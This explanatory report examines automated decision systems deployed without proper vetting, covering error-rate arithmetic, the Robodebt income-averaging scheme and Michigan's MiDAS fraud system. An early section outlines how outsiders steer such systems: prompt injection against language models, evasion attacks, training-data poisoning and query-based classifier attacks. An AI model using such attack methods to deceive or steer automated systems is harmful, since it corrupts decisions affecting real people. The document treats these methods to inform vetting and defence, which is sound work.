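# Automated decision systems deployed without proper vetting, and how outsiders push them off their goals

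## What vetting means and how outsiders can steer a decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, payments or physical actions, or that strongly shapes decisions a human signs off on. Welfare agencies use such systems to look for overpayments, hospitals to spot patients who are getting worse, trading firms to place orders, and robotaxi companies to decide when a car must stop. Some organisations deploy them without checking that they decide correctly. Many of these systems are also exposed to people who gain from wrong decisions.

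Vetting means checking, before and during use, that a system decides correctly, lawfully and safely in its actual setting. An outsider is a person or group that neither runs nor owns the system but can affect its inputs. Manipulation is anything an outsider does deliberately to make the system decide differently than its operator intends.

### What counts as a decision system

Canada's federal rules define automated decision systems broadly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system that only gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation is in scope, even if the officer signs off on the decision. California's 2025 employment rules, as the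 law firm Ogletree quotes them, likewise include a process that "facilitates human decision making". This breadth matters because operators often point to the person who signed off when something goes wrong.

These definitions cover three kinds of system, and each needs a different kind of checking. In a fixed-rule system, people write every condition, such as paying a certain benefit if declared income is under a certain sum. Anyone with the code can read why the system decided as it did. A learned statistical model gets its rule from past cases. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of a spam filter that learns from emails people have labelled "spam" or "not spam". Nobody wrote that rule, so the main way to find out how the model behaves is to run it on cases whose answers are known. A language model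 learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one), and an operator steers it with written instructions. Material from outsiders also reaches it as text, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, someone places text where the model will read it, written so that the model treats it as an instruction.

Legal definitions of "AI" leave out some automated decision systems. The European Commission reads the EU's AI Act as excluding systems that use only rules written by people. The Government of Canada exempts systems that only "automate calculations" or apply plain statutory criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. That exemption probably spares departments some unnecessary paperwork, but a calculation can be the wrong one to use, and a computer can apply it to a whole population as easily as it can apply a learned model.

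### What vetting has to establish

Vetting includes checking that the rule a system applies is lawful and makes sense. Software can follow its specification perfectly even when the specification breaks the law or rests on a false assumption. Testing the program against the specification will not reveal this, because the tests contain the same mistake. Someone who knows the law and someone who knows the subject have to read the rule itself. Under the 2023 text of Canada's directive, which the government amended in June 2025, departments had to bring in their lawyers "from the concept stage".

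A decision system with sound rules can still make wrong decisions if its data is wrong. *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, describes a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation who lost his chance of parole because of an error in the data behind his score. The score came from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Because COMPAS is proprietary, neither judges nor inmates know how it reaches its results. In the Netherlands, tax authorities used an algorithm to detect childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused about 30,000 parents. Many of those accusations came from incorrect records that the parents had no way to discover, according to AI as Normal Technology's *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*. Checking data therefore depends partly on showing people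 their own records, since often only they can spot the errors.

Then there is the matter of how often the system is wrong, where a single percentage can badly mislead. Four terms help:

- The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the thing sought, such as fraud or disease, is really present.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system flags.
- *Specificity* is the share of innocent or healthy cases that it leaves unflagged.
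- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are true ones.

Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent, and runs a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest claims | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| All claims | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

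The detector catches nine frauds in ten, yet only 9,000 of its 58,500 accusations are right, a positive predictive value of about 15%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The second term in the brackets keeps the value low. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high detection rate among fraudsters. Perfect sensitivity would raise the value only to about 17%, while a specificity of 99.9% would raise it to about 90%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this problem, since the detector is right on 95% of claims and a program that never flags anyone would be right on 99%.

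Error rates can also differ between groups in ways an average doesn't show. A specificity of 95% could be the average of 96% for nine-tenths of honest claimants and 86% for the remaining tenth, perhaps people with irregular work or unusual family arrangements. That tenth would receive 28% of the false accusations. An agency learns this only if it breaks its error rates down by group.

Results from one place may not hold in another. In a population where 10% of claims are fraudulent, the same detector would be right in two-thirds of its accusations. This is why external validation is valuable, in which people who did not build the system test it on data from a place or period not used to build it. Toronto used a tool to predict whether public beaches were safe for swimming, and city officials never checked its performance over the summer. The developer claimed accuracy above 90%, but AI as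 Normal Technology reports that the beaches stayed open on most of the days when the water was unsafe, and that the tool did worse than the older method of testing the water each day. Even a true accuracy of 90% would have shown little, because if the water is unsafe one day in ten, a tool that always predicts clean water is also 90% accurate.

Vetting also has to cover what happens when the system fails, because eventually it will. MITRE recommends working out beforehand which other systems a failure would affect and whether a backup exists, and cites airliners that carry three independent flight computers. An operator can begin with shadow testing, which means running the system on live cases and comparing its decisions with the right answers without acting on those decisions. In a staged release, the operator then uses the system on a few cases and adds more only if set conditions are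 met. A circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts the system when its behaviour passes a set limit, guards against failures too fast for a person to catch.

For slower failures, someone must have the authority to stop the system and enough information to know when to do so. Toronto's officials defended their tool by saying that a human always made the final decision, but this defence is hard to believe because they did not say how often that human had overruled the tool.

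Governments have started to make such questions part of their procedures. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. In the United States, a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) orders federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, or to stop using it. When FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the April 3, 2026 deadline, some had complied, others had reclassified their systems, and a few appeared to have missed it. Reclassifying a system may be proper, but it also removes the duty to test it.

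### Four routes for an outsider

An outsider can steer a decision system by changing its input, the data it learns from, the surroundings it observes, or the judgement of the people who review it.

The most direct way for outsiders to steer a decision system is to alter a case so that the trained model misjudges it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this evasion in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US standards institute NIST. Their examples include ID.me, a company whose face recognition several American states used to verify people claiming unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks. Real attackers do not seem to need much mathematics. Researchers studying a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages examined 4,600 pages that it had marked as uncertain and found 100 that someone had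 altered to deceive it, all with fairly simple image edits.

The second route is through training data, and it is open to outsiders whenever a system keeps learning from the people it deals with. The standard example is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users fed it abusive material, it began posting similar material, and Microsoft took it down in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, Vassilev and colleagues write, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt its filter so that later malicious messages would get through. A lasting change in how the filter treated everyone's mail would help the spammers more than a single misjudged message.

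Some systems monitor their surroundings instead of processing applications, and outsiders can steer them by changing what they observe. Researchers have altered stop signs so that vision software classified them as speed limit signs, even though the camera worked properly. In financial markets, some traders use spoofing, which means placing orders they intend to cancel in order to mislead other traders and their programs. A program can read the list of open orders correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about supply and demand.

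The last route is through human reviewers, and there is less evidence on how outsiders use it. An outsider might send a reviewer convincing forged documents, or submit so many doubtful cases that nobody has time to read them. Fooling the machine may often be enough, because people defer to it. MITRE cites an experiment that put 42 people in a simulated fire emergency with a robot to guide them out. The robot passed obvious exits and got lost, and 37 of them kept following it. Benefit officers have a case file and more time to decide than people escaping a fire, so the figure does not apply directly to them. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that a reviewer will catch what the software missed.

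### Adaptation, gaming, fraud and sabotage

People can change their behaviour in response to a scoring rule without attacking it. For example, a lender's model might give better scores to people with low debts. A borrower who pays off her loans has adapted honestly, because her score improves as a result of her becoming a safer borrower, which is what the lender wanted to know. Another borrower moves his debt elsewhere for the week in which the lender measures it. If he tells no lies, he is gaming the rule, because he raises his score without reducing his risk. A third borrower who invents a salary is committing fraud. A saboteur wants the system to work badly, whether or not he gets a better decision himself.

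The European Commission distinguishes a system's objectives, the goals of the task it performs internally, from its intended purpose, the use its provider has in mind. Gaming exploits differences between the two. In formal models of gaming, people weigh the disadvantages of changing a measured behaviour against the benefit of a better score. A field experiment in Kenya has tested this idea.

People disagree about which attempts to influence a decision system are legitimate, partly because the operator and the applicant may have different ideas of what a measure is for. A job applicant who rewrites her CV in the vocabulary of the advertisement might be explaining her experience clearly, gaming a keyword filter, or both. Intent is also hard to prove. A late or missing document looks the same whether the sender was confused or acting deliberately, so an agency that treats every irregularity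 as fraud will accuse a lot of confused people.

Under the definition above, whether an act counts as manipulation depends on what the operator intends, and the operator can be in the wrong. The Dutch benefits algorithm, for example, used dual nationality as an input. A parent who left a second nationality off a form would have been manipulating the system, though many people would call it self-defence.

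### Where the two problems meet and where they part

People affected by a bad decision may care little whether it came from a fault or from someone's interference. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States about automated decisions in medical insurance, hiring, prison sentencing and mortgages. Participants tended to see manipulated outcomes as failures of accuracy.

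There are also practical reasons to treat the problems together. An untested system has weaknesses its operator does not know about, and a manipulator has a motive to look for them and often needs no inside knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques can fool a classifier by submitting queries, typically fewer than 1,000, and observing the answers. An operator who never measured error rates would also struggle to notice an attack, because he has no normal rate to compare against.

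Manipulation also makes ordinary errors worse. Suppose the fraudsters in the example above learn to avoid the detector, and its sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%. It now catches 5,000 frauds but still flags 49,500 honest claimants, so the share of accusations that are correct drops from 15% to about 9%. If the agency responds by lowering the threshold for suspicion, it will flag even more honest people.

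A decision system can fail even when nobody is trying to deceive it, as the tool for predicting bacteria in Toronto's lake did. MITRE recounts that Uber's self-driving test car was not programmed to recognise pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, which endangered people who were only trying to cross the road. Good results on ordinary cases are also weak evidence that a system can handle cases designed to deceive it. Even defences built for that purpose have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues describe one team that got past 10 methods for detecting deceptive inputs and another that broke 13 published defences.

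The remedies can also conflict with each other. Training a model on deceptive examples makes it harder to fool but usually reduces its accuracy on honest ones. Canada's directive requires departments to give people a meaningful explanation of how and why a system reached its decision, but a detailed explanation also shows manipulators which facts to change. Withholding the explanation protects the rule from gaming but leaves an honest claimant unable to show that the agency has her income wrong.

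## Robodebt: welfare debts calculated from averaged income

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used tax records to accuse hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients of under-reporting their wages. Officials first called the scheme the "PAYG Clean Up", after the pay-as-you-go tax that employers withhold from wages, and later the Online Compliance Intervention. The public called it Robodebt. It used no machine learning. Its central rule divided a person's annual wages by the number of fortnights in the year and treated the result as the person's earnings in each fortnight. This use of averaging was unlawful, and it gave the wrong figure for most people.

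The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through its Centrelink programme, devised and ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy and legislation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, later worked out who in the two departments had known what.

### How a tax record became a debt

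Entitlement to these benefits depends on a person's earnings each fortnight, so recipients report them fortnightly. Employers report wages to the tax office as a total for the year, or for whatever part of it they list as the period of employment. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) described how DHS combined the two sets of figures. Richard Glenn was then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies.

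1. Software compared the wages on a person's tax record with the earnings the person had declared to Centrelink.
2. Where the two differed, DHS sent a letter asking the person to go online and confirm or update the income figure.
3. If the person did not answer, left gaps or accepted the tax figure, the software spread the wages evenly over the fortnights of the recorded employment.
4. Wherever that average was high enough to reduce the benefit below what Centrelink had paid, the software counted an overpayment. DHS then demanded the money back, often with a 10% "recovery fee" on top.

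The third step also affected careful people. A casual security guard, whom Glenn calls Mr S, accepted the yearly total because it was correct, not realising that DHS would average it. He said he had claimed benefit only when he had no work. DHS billed him A$3,777, then reduced the debt to zero after he supplied more detail.

Before Robodebt, staff did most of this work. Data matching produced roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and DHS investigated the 20,000 or so it ranked as riskiest. A compliance officer examined the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, used legal powers to get wage records from the employer. Under Robodebt, DHS stopped asking employers. Recipients had to find the evidence themselves, for years as far back as 2010–11, although the tax office requires people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years. Because staff had so little left to do, DHS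 planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, nearly 40 times the old number.

That expansion should have worried someone. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, from the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, reproduces the Royal Commission's conclusion that the 20,000 files officers used to pick each year had probably already yielded most of the overpayments. If so, a smaller share of the remaining files would have contained real debts, and even the old, careful method would have found less in them. The planners seem to have assumed that there were about as many debts as discrepancies.

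### What averaging does to an uneven income

In an example with simplified rates, a student's benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150. For 13 fortnights she studies, earns nothing and collects the full amount. Then she stops claiming, takes a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, or A$26,000 in all. She has reported everything truthfully and owes nothing. But if her tax record gives the whole year as her period of employment, the software divides A$26,000 by 26 and gets A$1,000 a fortnight.

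| In each of the 13 benefit fortnights | Actual | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | (A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$425 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$75 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |
| **Debt over 13 fortnights** | **A$0** | **A$5,525** |

With the recovery fee, the bill comes to A$6,077.50.

The false debt arises because averaging moves wages from fortnights when she had a job to fortnights when she did not. Averaging can also understate a debt. Suppose another student collects the full benefit for 13 fortnights without reporting the A$1,000 he earns in each, then stops both working and claiming. He owes A$5,525. Averaged over the year, his earnings drop to A$500 a fortnight and his calculated debt to A$2,275, less than half of what he owes. Glenn saw that averaging erred in both directions and asked DHS whether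 it had modelled how many debts would be too high or too low, but DHS had not done so.

Averaging works for someone whose pay is the same every fortnight, but few people on benefits earn that way. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed DSS data for the Royal Commission, reported in The Conversation that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and around 5% of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income across the year. Of the people whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight.

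Inaccurate employment dates from employers could make the errors worse. One woman in Glenn's report claimed benefits only after leaving her job in November 2010. The tax data showed her working for the same business all year, and DHS billed her A$5,875 before reducing the debt to zero. Another complainant owed A$332, not the A$2,203 that DHS first demanded.

### Warnings before the launch

In June 2014, compliance staff at DHS wrote the first proposal for the scheme. They said that legislation was "not a barrier", relying on a section of the Social Security Act that permits averaging only in specific circumstances. None of the main drafters was a lawyer. DSS officials reacted badly when they heard the idea in October and asked their own lawyers, who advised that a debt from "annual smoothing" might not be "derived consistently with the legislative framework". According to LSJ, a law society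 journal, this advice dates from November 2014, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that DSS passed it to DHS at the time.

In 2014 DHS ran its own comparison of averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, but this was a direct test of the method, and the method failed. By December staff were circulating drafts of a proposal for Cabinet.

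In January 2015 DSS told DHS in writing that the plan would need new legislation. Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager responsible, removed the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" and the reference to changing the law from the draft brief for the minister. DSS restored part of its objection. The brief that the Social Services minister, Scott Morrison, signed on 20 February included the need for legislative change, but a reader could easily miss that averaging was the reason.

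The version that went to Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee in March did not mention averaging and said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it on 25 March as one of 51 budget proposals from the portfolio. A minister who had not followed the drafting was unlikely to spot the problem. Morrison was better placed to do so, and the Royal Commission concluded that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared.

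The scheme was meant to save money. Morrison had made it clear, in public and to senior officials, that he wanted savings from the welfare budget, and DHS could not deliver the savings it had promised without averaging. The Royal Commission described a department under intense pressure, where people with doubts either kept quiet or were ignored.

DHS piloted the procedure after the government had approved it. (Glenn's report places the pilot before approval, but the Royal Commission's chronology dates it to May and June 2015.) Staff tried the procedure by hand on 2,600 people, and about 60% did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. Because DHS averaged the income of people who did not respond, it could now expect around 60% of its reviews to end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, but a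 November email recorded that Withnell had said it would not go to her.

DHS began running a manual version of the scheme on 1 July 2015 and worked through 100,000 discrepancies that way. It put the first 1,000 cases into the automated system in July 2016 and opened it fully in September. Releasing a system in stages is a safeguard only if someone is willing to stop the release, and the Royal Commission concluded that stopping was never an option because the savings had already been promised.

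### Reviewers after the launch

By December 2016, large numbers of complaints had reached the newspapers. Inside DHS, compliance officer Colleen Taylor had been telling her superiors for most of that year that the process could not gather the information needed for a proper investigation. In January 2017 she wrote to Campbell directly. Campbell told staff that DHS had not changed how it assessed income.

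Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which can overturn benefit decisions. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He ordered DHS to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain. DHS did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not cite the ruling, and DHS kept averaging their income. After a similar ruling in May 2018, a departmental lawyer noted that an appeal would bring the question of legality into the open and undermine the scheme's "whole approach". Appeals can show an agency where its system goes wrong, but neither department had a procedure for reading these rulings together.

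The Ombudsman's investigation, which began in January 2017, was the best chance to stop the scheme. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of DSS, and several colleagues knew about the 2014 legal advice but did not mention it when they met the investigators on 16 January. DSS then asked one of the lawyers behind that advice to write new advice, and this time she argued that averaged data could justify a debt as a last resort. The Royal Commission found the new advice wrong and thought pressure from a DSS official had influenced it.

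In February the investigators asked DSS for the legal basis of averaging, and Wilson decided to withhold the 2014 advice. But DHS had meanwhile given them the brief that Morrison signed in 2015, which referred to legislative change, and they wanted to know what had happened to that change. On 1 March DSS sent them both pieces of advice and said that DHS had adjusted the process to meet DSS's concerns, although DHS had not done so.

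Glenn published his report in April. He criticised the letters, the website and the burden on people looking for old payslips, and he suggested that DHS check a sizeable sample of its debts. On the central question, however, he was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". He had checked the program only against its own rules. Even the student's A$5,525 counts as accurate by that standard, because the software did the sum correctly with the figures it had.

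The Royal Commission blamed the departments for deceiving the Ombudsman, but it also blamed the Ombudsman's office for never obtaining its own legal advice or using its powers to compel answers when the documents were plainly incomplete. For two years both departments cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

Other reviews had no more effect. In 2017 DHS hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, which nearly finished a critical report, but DHS never took delivery of it. In 2018 DSS asked the law firm Clayton Utz whether averaging was legal. The firm sent an unwelcome draft in August, and DSS paid the invoice without having the advice finished.

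Early in 2019 a new Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, drafted a follow-up report with a section on whether averaging was legal. Renée Leon, who now headed DHS, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that his comments might prejudice a court case, and he took the section out. On 27 March government lawyers advised her that the woman suing DHS had good prospects, but she did not correct what she had told Manthorpe. A week later the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced that DHS had made "significant progress" on his office's earlier recommendations.

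Legal action finally worked. A Ms Masterton sued in the Federal Court in February 2019, and DHS recalculated her debt within days. A second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in June. She had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and studied in the second, much like the student in the example. In both cases the government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. But its own lawyers had advised it to consult the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, and DHS did so after a five-month delay. On 24 September he advised that averaging did not comply with the law. The responsible minister did not hear of this opinion until 29 October. On 19 November he announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income, almost exactly five years after DSS lawyers had first warned against doing so. The government then conceded Amato's case.

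### The case for the scheme

Robodebt's defenders correctly noted that the government had matched tax and welfare records since the 1990s and that Centrelink staff had used averaging before. People received a letter and could correct their figures before DHS raised a debt, and they could ask for a reassessment afterwards. Critics who cited a "20 per cent error rate" were also mistaken, as Glenn pointed out. That figure was the share of letter recipients who turned out to have no debt once they had explained the discrepancy. Asking for an explanation is not an accusation, and the share had been about the same under the old manual process.

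The Royal Commission's answer was that DHS had kept the old ingredients and changed how it used them. Officers had averaged income seldom, usually with the recipient's agreement and with other evidence that the pay was regular. Now the software did it automatically whenever better information was missing. Officers had treated tax data as a reason to investigate, whereas DHS now acted on it as proof. The burden of disproving a debt passed to the recipient, for periods up to five years earlier and with a penalty for failing. That penalty presupposed that the person had broken the law by not reporting income, and the only evidence was the average. (Michigan's unemployment agency went further and issued false findings of fraud.)

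The Royal Commission said DHS described averaging as a "last resort" with "metronomic regularity". But from 2017–18 to 2019–20, staff and software used it in somewhere between 52% and 66% of debt calculations.

The argument over the 20% also distracted both sides from the more important question of how many of the remaining 80% were billed the right amount. The woman who owed A$332 but was billed A$2,203 would count as a success in those statistics. The 2014 comparison with manual calculations had come close to measuring how often the amounts were right, but DHS did not publish it or repeat it on real debts.

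### What it cost

Mortgage Business reported that DHS raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. That is an average of roughly A$4,000 each. DHS recovered money by cutting debtors' current benefits and seizing their tax refunds, and it could seek an order to stop a debtor from leaving the country. It also hired debt collectors on commission.

Many people told the Royal Commission that the accusation itself did lasting damage. The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence about what the scheme had done to their sons. The inquiry linked a third death to a letter DHS sent in 2017, and was confident there had been other such deaths. The total is unknown because no agency could reliably collect that figure. By July 2017 Alan Tudge, the Human Services minister, knew of two suicides in which the families named the scheme as a factor, but he did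 not order a comprehensive review.

After averaging ended, the government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In November 2020 it settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* lists A$112 million in compensation among the scheme's costs. SBS reported that the Royal Commission advised against a further compensation scheme because it thought one would be too complex to set up, and that it preferred an increase in benefit rates.

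The government had budgeted for Robodebt to save A$4.77 billion. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme instead made a net loss of A$565 million, bringing in A$406 million and costing A$971 million to build, run and dismantle.

### Deception from inside

In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal body then only days old. In March 2026 the new commission's report, *Operation Myrtleford*, found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by intentionally misleading DSS officers while they prepared the Cabinet submission in 2015, and Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct: Morrison, Campbell, the DHS chief counsel Annette Musolino and the DSS official Catherine Halbert.

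Neither Withnell nor Wilson faces prosecution as a result. The National Anti-Corruption Commission decides on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt and could not hear key admissions that witnesses made during the investigation. The anti-corruption inquiry cleared the other four, but it considered only whether particular acts were corrupt, so what the Royal Commission said about their judgement still stands.

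The people who deceived Robodebt's reviewers worked for the departments that ran it. This failure of vetting was hard to guard against because Cabinet and the Ombudsman both relied on those departments to tell them what the system did and what the lawyers had said about it. No outsider manipulated the system, and nobody fed it false data or looked for weaknesses in its rules.

Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations are meant to reduce that reliance. Departments that send proposals to Cabinet would have to attach any legal advice on the need for new legislation, and public servants would have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman. Agencies that automate decisions would make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and a public body would have the power to audit them. According to Services Australia, the successor to DHS, the government has accepted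 56 of the recommendations, some only in principle.

Making the rules available would probably not have been enough. By January 2017, journalists, welfare groups and Centrelink's own staff had publicly described how averaging produced false debts, yet the scheme ran for almost three more years. The proposed audit body would not have ended it sooner unless it also had the power to make a department stop.

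## Michigan's unemployment system: false fraud findings, then large-scale fraud

In October 2013, nearly two years before Robodebt began, the US state of Michigan started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), software that could issue unemployment fraud rulings without any employee's involvement. Most of those rulings were wrong. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped using MiDAS to decide fraud cases on its own in 2015. During the pandemic, the agency made the opposite mistake with the same system and paid billions of dollars on claims that were probably fraudulent.

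### How MiDAS decided that someone had committed fraud

The agency was short of money when it commissioned MiDAS. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, and the state's auditor thought it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. It was also running on a 30-year-old mainframe, which cost about $44 million to replace, according to Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*. The agency expected to need over 400 fewer employees with the new system, a cut of about a third of its staff.

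Like Robodebt, MiDAS followed rules that people had written. It searched claimants' records for discrepancies and sent a questionnaire when it found one. It then issued a decision and, if it found fraud, started collecting the money by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), called this "auto-adjudication".

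The software recorded fraud if a claimant did not return the questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers, according to Justia's summary of a later appeal ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). An unreturned questionnaire was poor evidence of fraud, because many of the accused had probably never seen it. Kohl, a law professor who has represented some of the accused, writes in *Automated Stategraft* that MiDAS went back over claims from as early as 2007 and that the agency sent decisions to addresses people had long since left. Those who did get the forms could easily misread them. A federal judge later found that the wording did not adequately tell people they were accused of fraud.

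Charette also reports that MiDAS apparently based some findings on missing or corrupt records, and that it accused people who had never received benefits. The agency used a form of income averaging, and Stephen Geskey, the lawyer who ran its policy unit, never reviewed whether that was legal.

Even a real discrepancy does not show that anyone meant to deceive. When the Michigan agency found fraud rather than a mistake, it charged a 400% penalty plus interest on top of repayment, so a person who had received $10,000 owed at least $50,000. One of Kohl's clients, a disabled veteran, had collected $8,946 and ended up owing more than $50,000. Anyone who did not appeal within 30 days lost the right to argue the facts, even if the decision had gone to the wrong address.

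### Why the agency kept it running

Soon after the launch, the number of people suspected of fraud rose to about five times the old average. The fund that received penalties and interest grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. The agency took these increases as success, but both figures could rise whether the system was catching more fraud or making more mistakes. Appeals were better evidence of its accuracy. Lawyers who represented claimants saw a surge in appeals, and judges threw out one accusation after another.

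Warnings also came from inside the agency. Geskey testified that he had advised against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* leaves open whether he gave that advice to Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became director in April 2014, or to her predecessor. Moffet-Massey said she knew of no real problems with the system and that "it did what we thought it was to do."

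The division of labour made it hard for anyone else to notice. The collections unit pursued debts but had no say in whether they were valid, and its head could not stop a collection. When claimants called to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers. Another unit assembled files to help the state oppose bankrupt claimants' requests to cancel their debts, but it had no procedure for checking the fraud findings in those files.

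Around August 2015 Moffet-Massey had the automatic fraud decisions switched off because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. She did not concede that the automatic decisions were unlawful. In September the US Department of Labor warned her that every fraud finding needs a complete investigation and that an automated system is not allowed to make the finding. She replied that her staff had searched the manuals and found no such limit. In November the department formally concluded that the agency had broken federal rules.

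### Three error rates

The agency then reviewed its old findings in stages, and people often confuse the results.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Findings that were wrong | Wrong findings, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review, computer alone | about 22,000 | 93% | 20,000 |
| Full review, computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Full review, some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The first result came out in December 2016. Michigan Public's *State review* reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases and that reviewers had looked at only some of them. Courthouse News put the number of people wrongly accused at 20,000 or more, which implies about 22,000 cases reviewed at an error rate of 93%. Kohl applies the 93% to more than 60,000 findings, which would make about 56,000 of them wrong, but the full review's figures, as given by Charette, add up to about 44,000.

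The larger computer-only group probably includes the cases from the first review. If so, about three-quarters of the remaining findings in that group were wrong, and the first batch had a higher error rate than the group as a whole. Even so, only 15% of the software's accusations across the whole group were correct, and checking a small random sample by hand would have shown this in the first weeks.

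Nobody assigned the cases at random, so the last two rows of the table don't show that people halved the error rate. Suppose 20% of fraud findings are wrong when claimants answer the questionnaire and 95% are wrong when they don't, regardless of who decides. If claimants had answered in 13% of the computer's cases and 68% of the staff's, the error rates would be 85% and 44% even though the staff had improved nothing. But if staff got the hardest cases, they may have reduced errors by more than the difference between the two rates. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a proper investigation to a clerk pressing a key.

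Having a person somewhere in the process was not enough to prevent false fraud findings. Of the findings that involved a person, 44%, or nearly 10,000, were also wrong.

### Lawsuits and repayment

A first federal lawsuit ended in January 2017 with an apology from the agency. Patti Jo Cahoo and other claimants then sued the contractors behind MiDAS and several officials. The district judge let the claims against Moffet-Massey and Geskey go forward, but in 2023 an appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated any clearly established law. This standard is harder for claimants to meet when a practice is new, because a court is less likely to have already ruled against it. Moffet-Massey had argued that nobody had automated fraud decisions in this way before.

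In July 2017 a state appeal court dismissed a separate class action, *Bauserman*, because the claimants had missed the filing deadline. They appealed to Michigan's Supreme Court, and the case ended in January 2024 with a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, or some $6,700 each before any legal fees. The state had also been refunding money to people it had wrongly penalised, and legislators cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%. Even so, Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency was still garnishing the wages of some people who had missed the 30-day limit.

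### The surge of 2020

Before the pandemic, the agency received about 5,000 new claims in an average week. In the spring of 2020 it received more than 388,000 in a single week, five times the previous record, according to the State of Michigan's *Gov. Whitmer solidifies anti fraud measures to protect unemployed workers* (2021). Thieves saw an opportunity, and in May the US Secret Service warned states about a Nigerian fraud ring that was claiming benefits with stolen identities, many belonging to school employees, government staff and emergency workers.

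The state hired the consultancy Deloitte to reconstruct what had gone wrong, and the Michigan Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity (2020) published the findings. They are not an audit, and Deloitte did not verify the information the agency supplied. But they give dates for most of the relevant decisions, so it is possible to distinguish what the law required, what managers chose, and what the software did.

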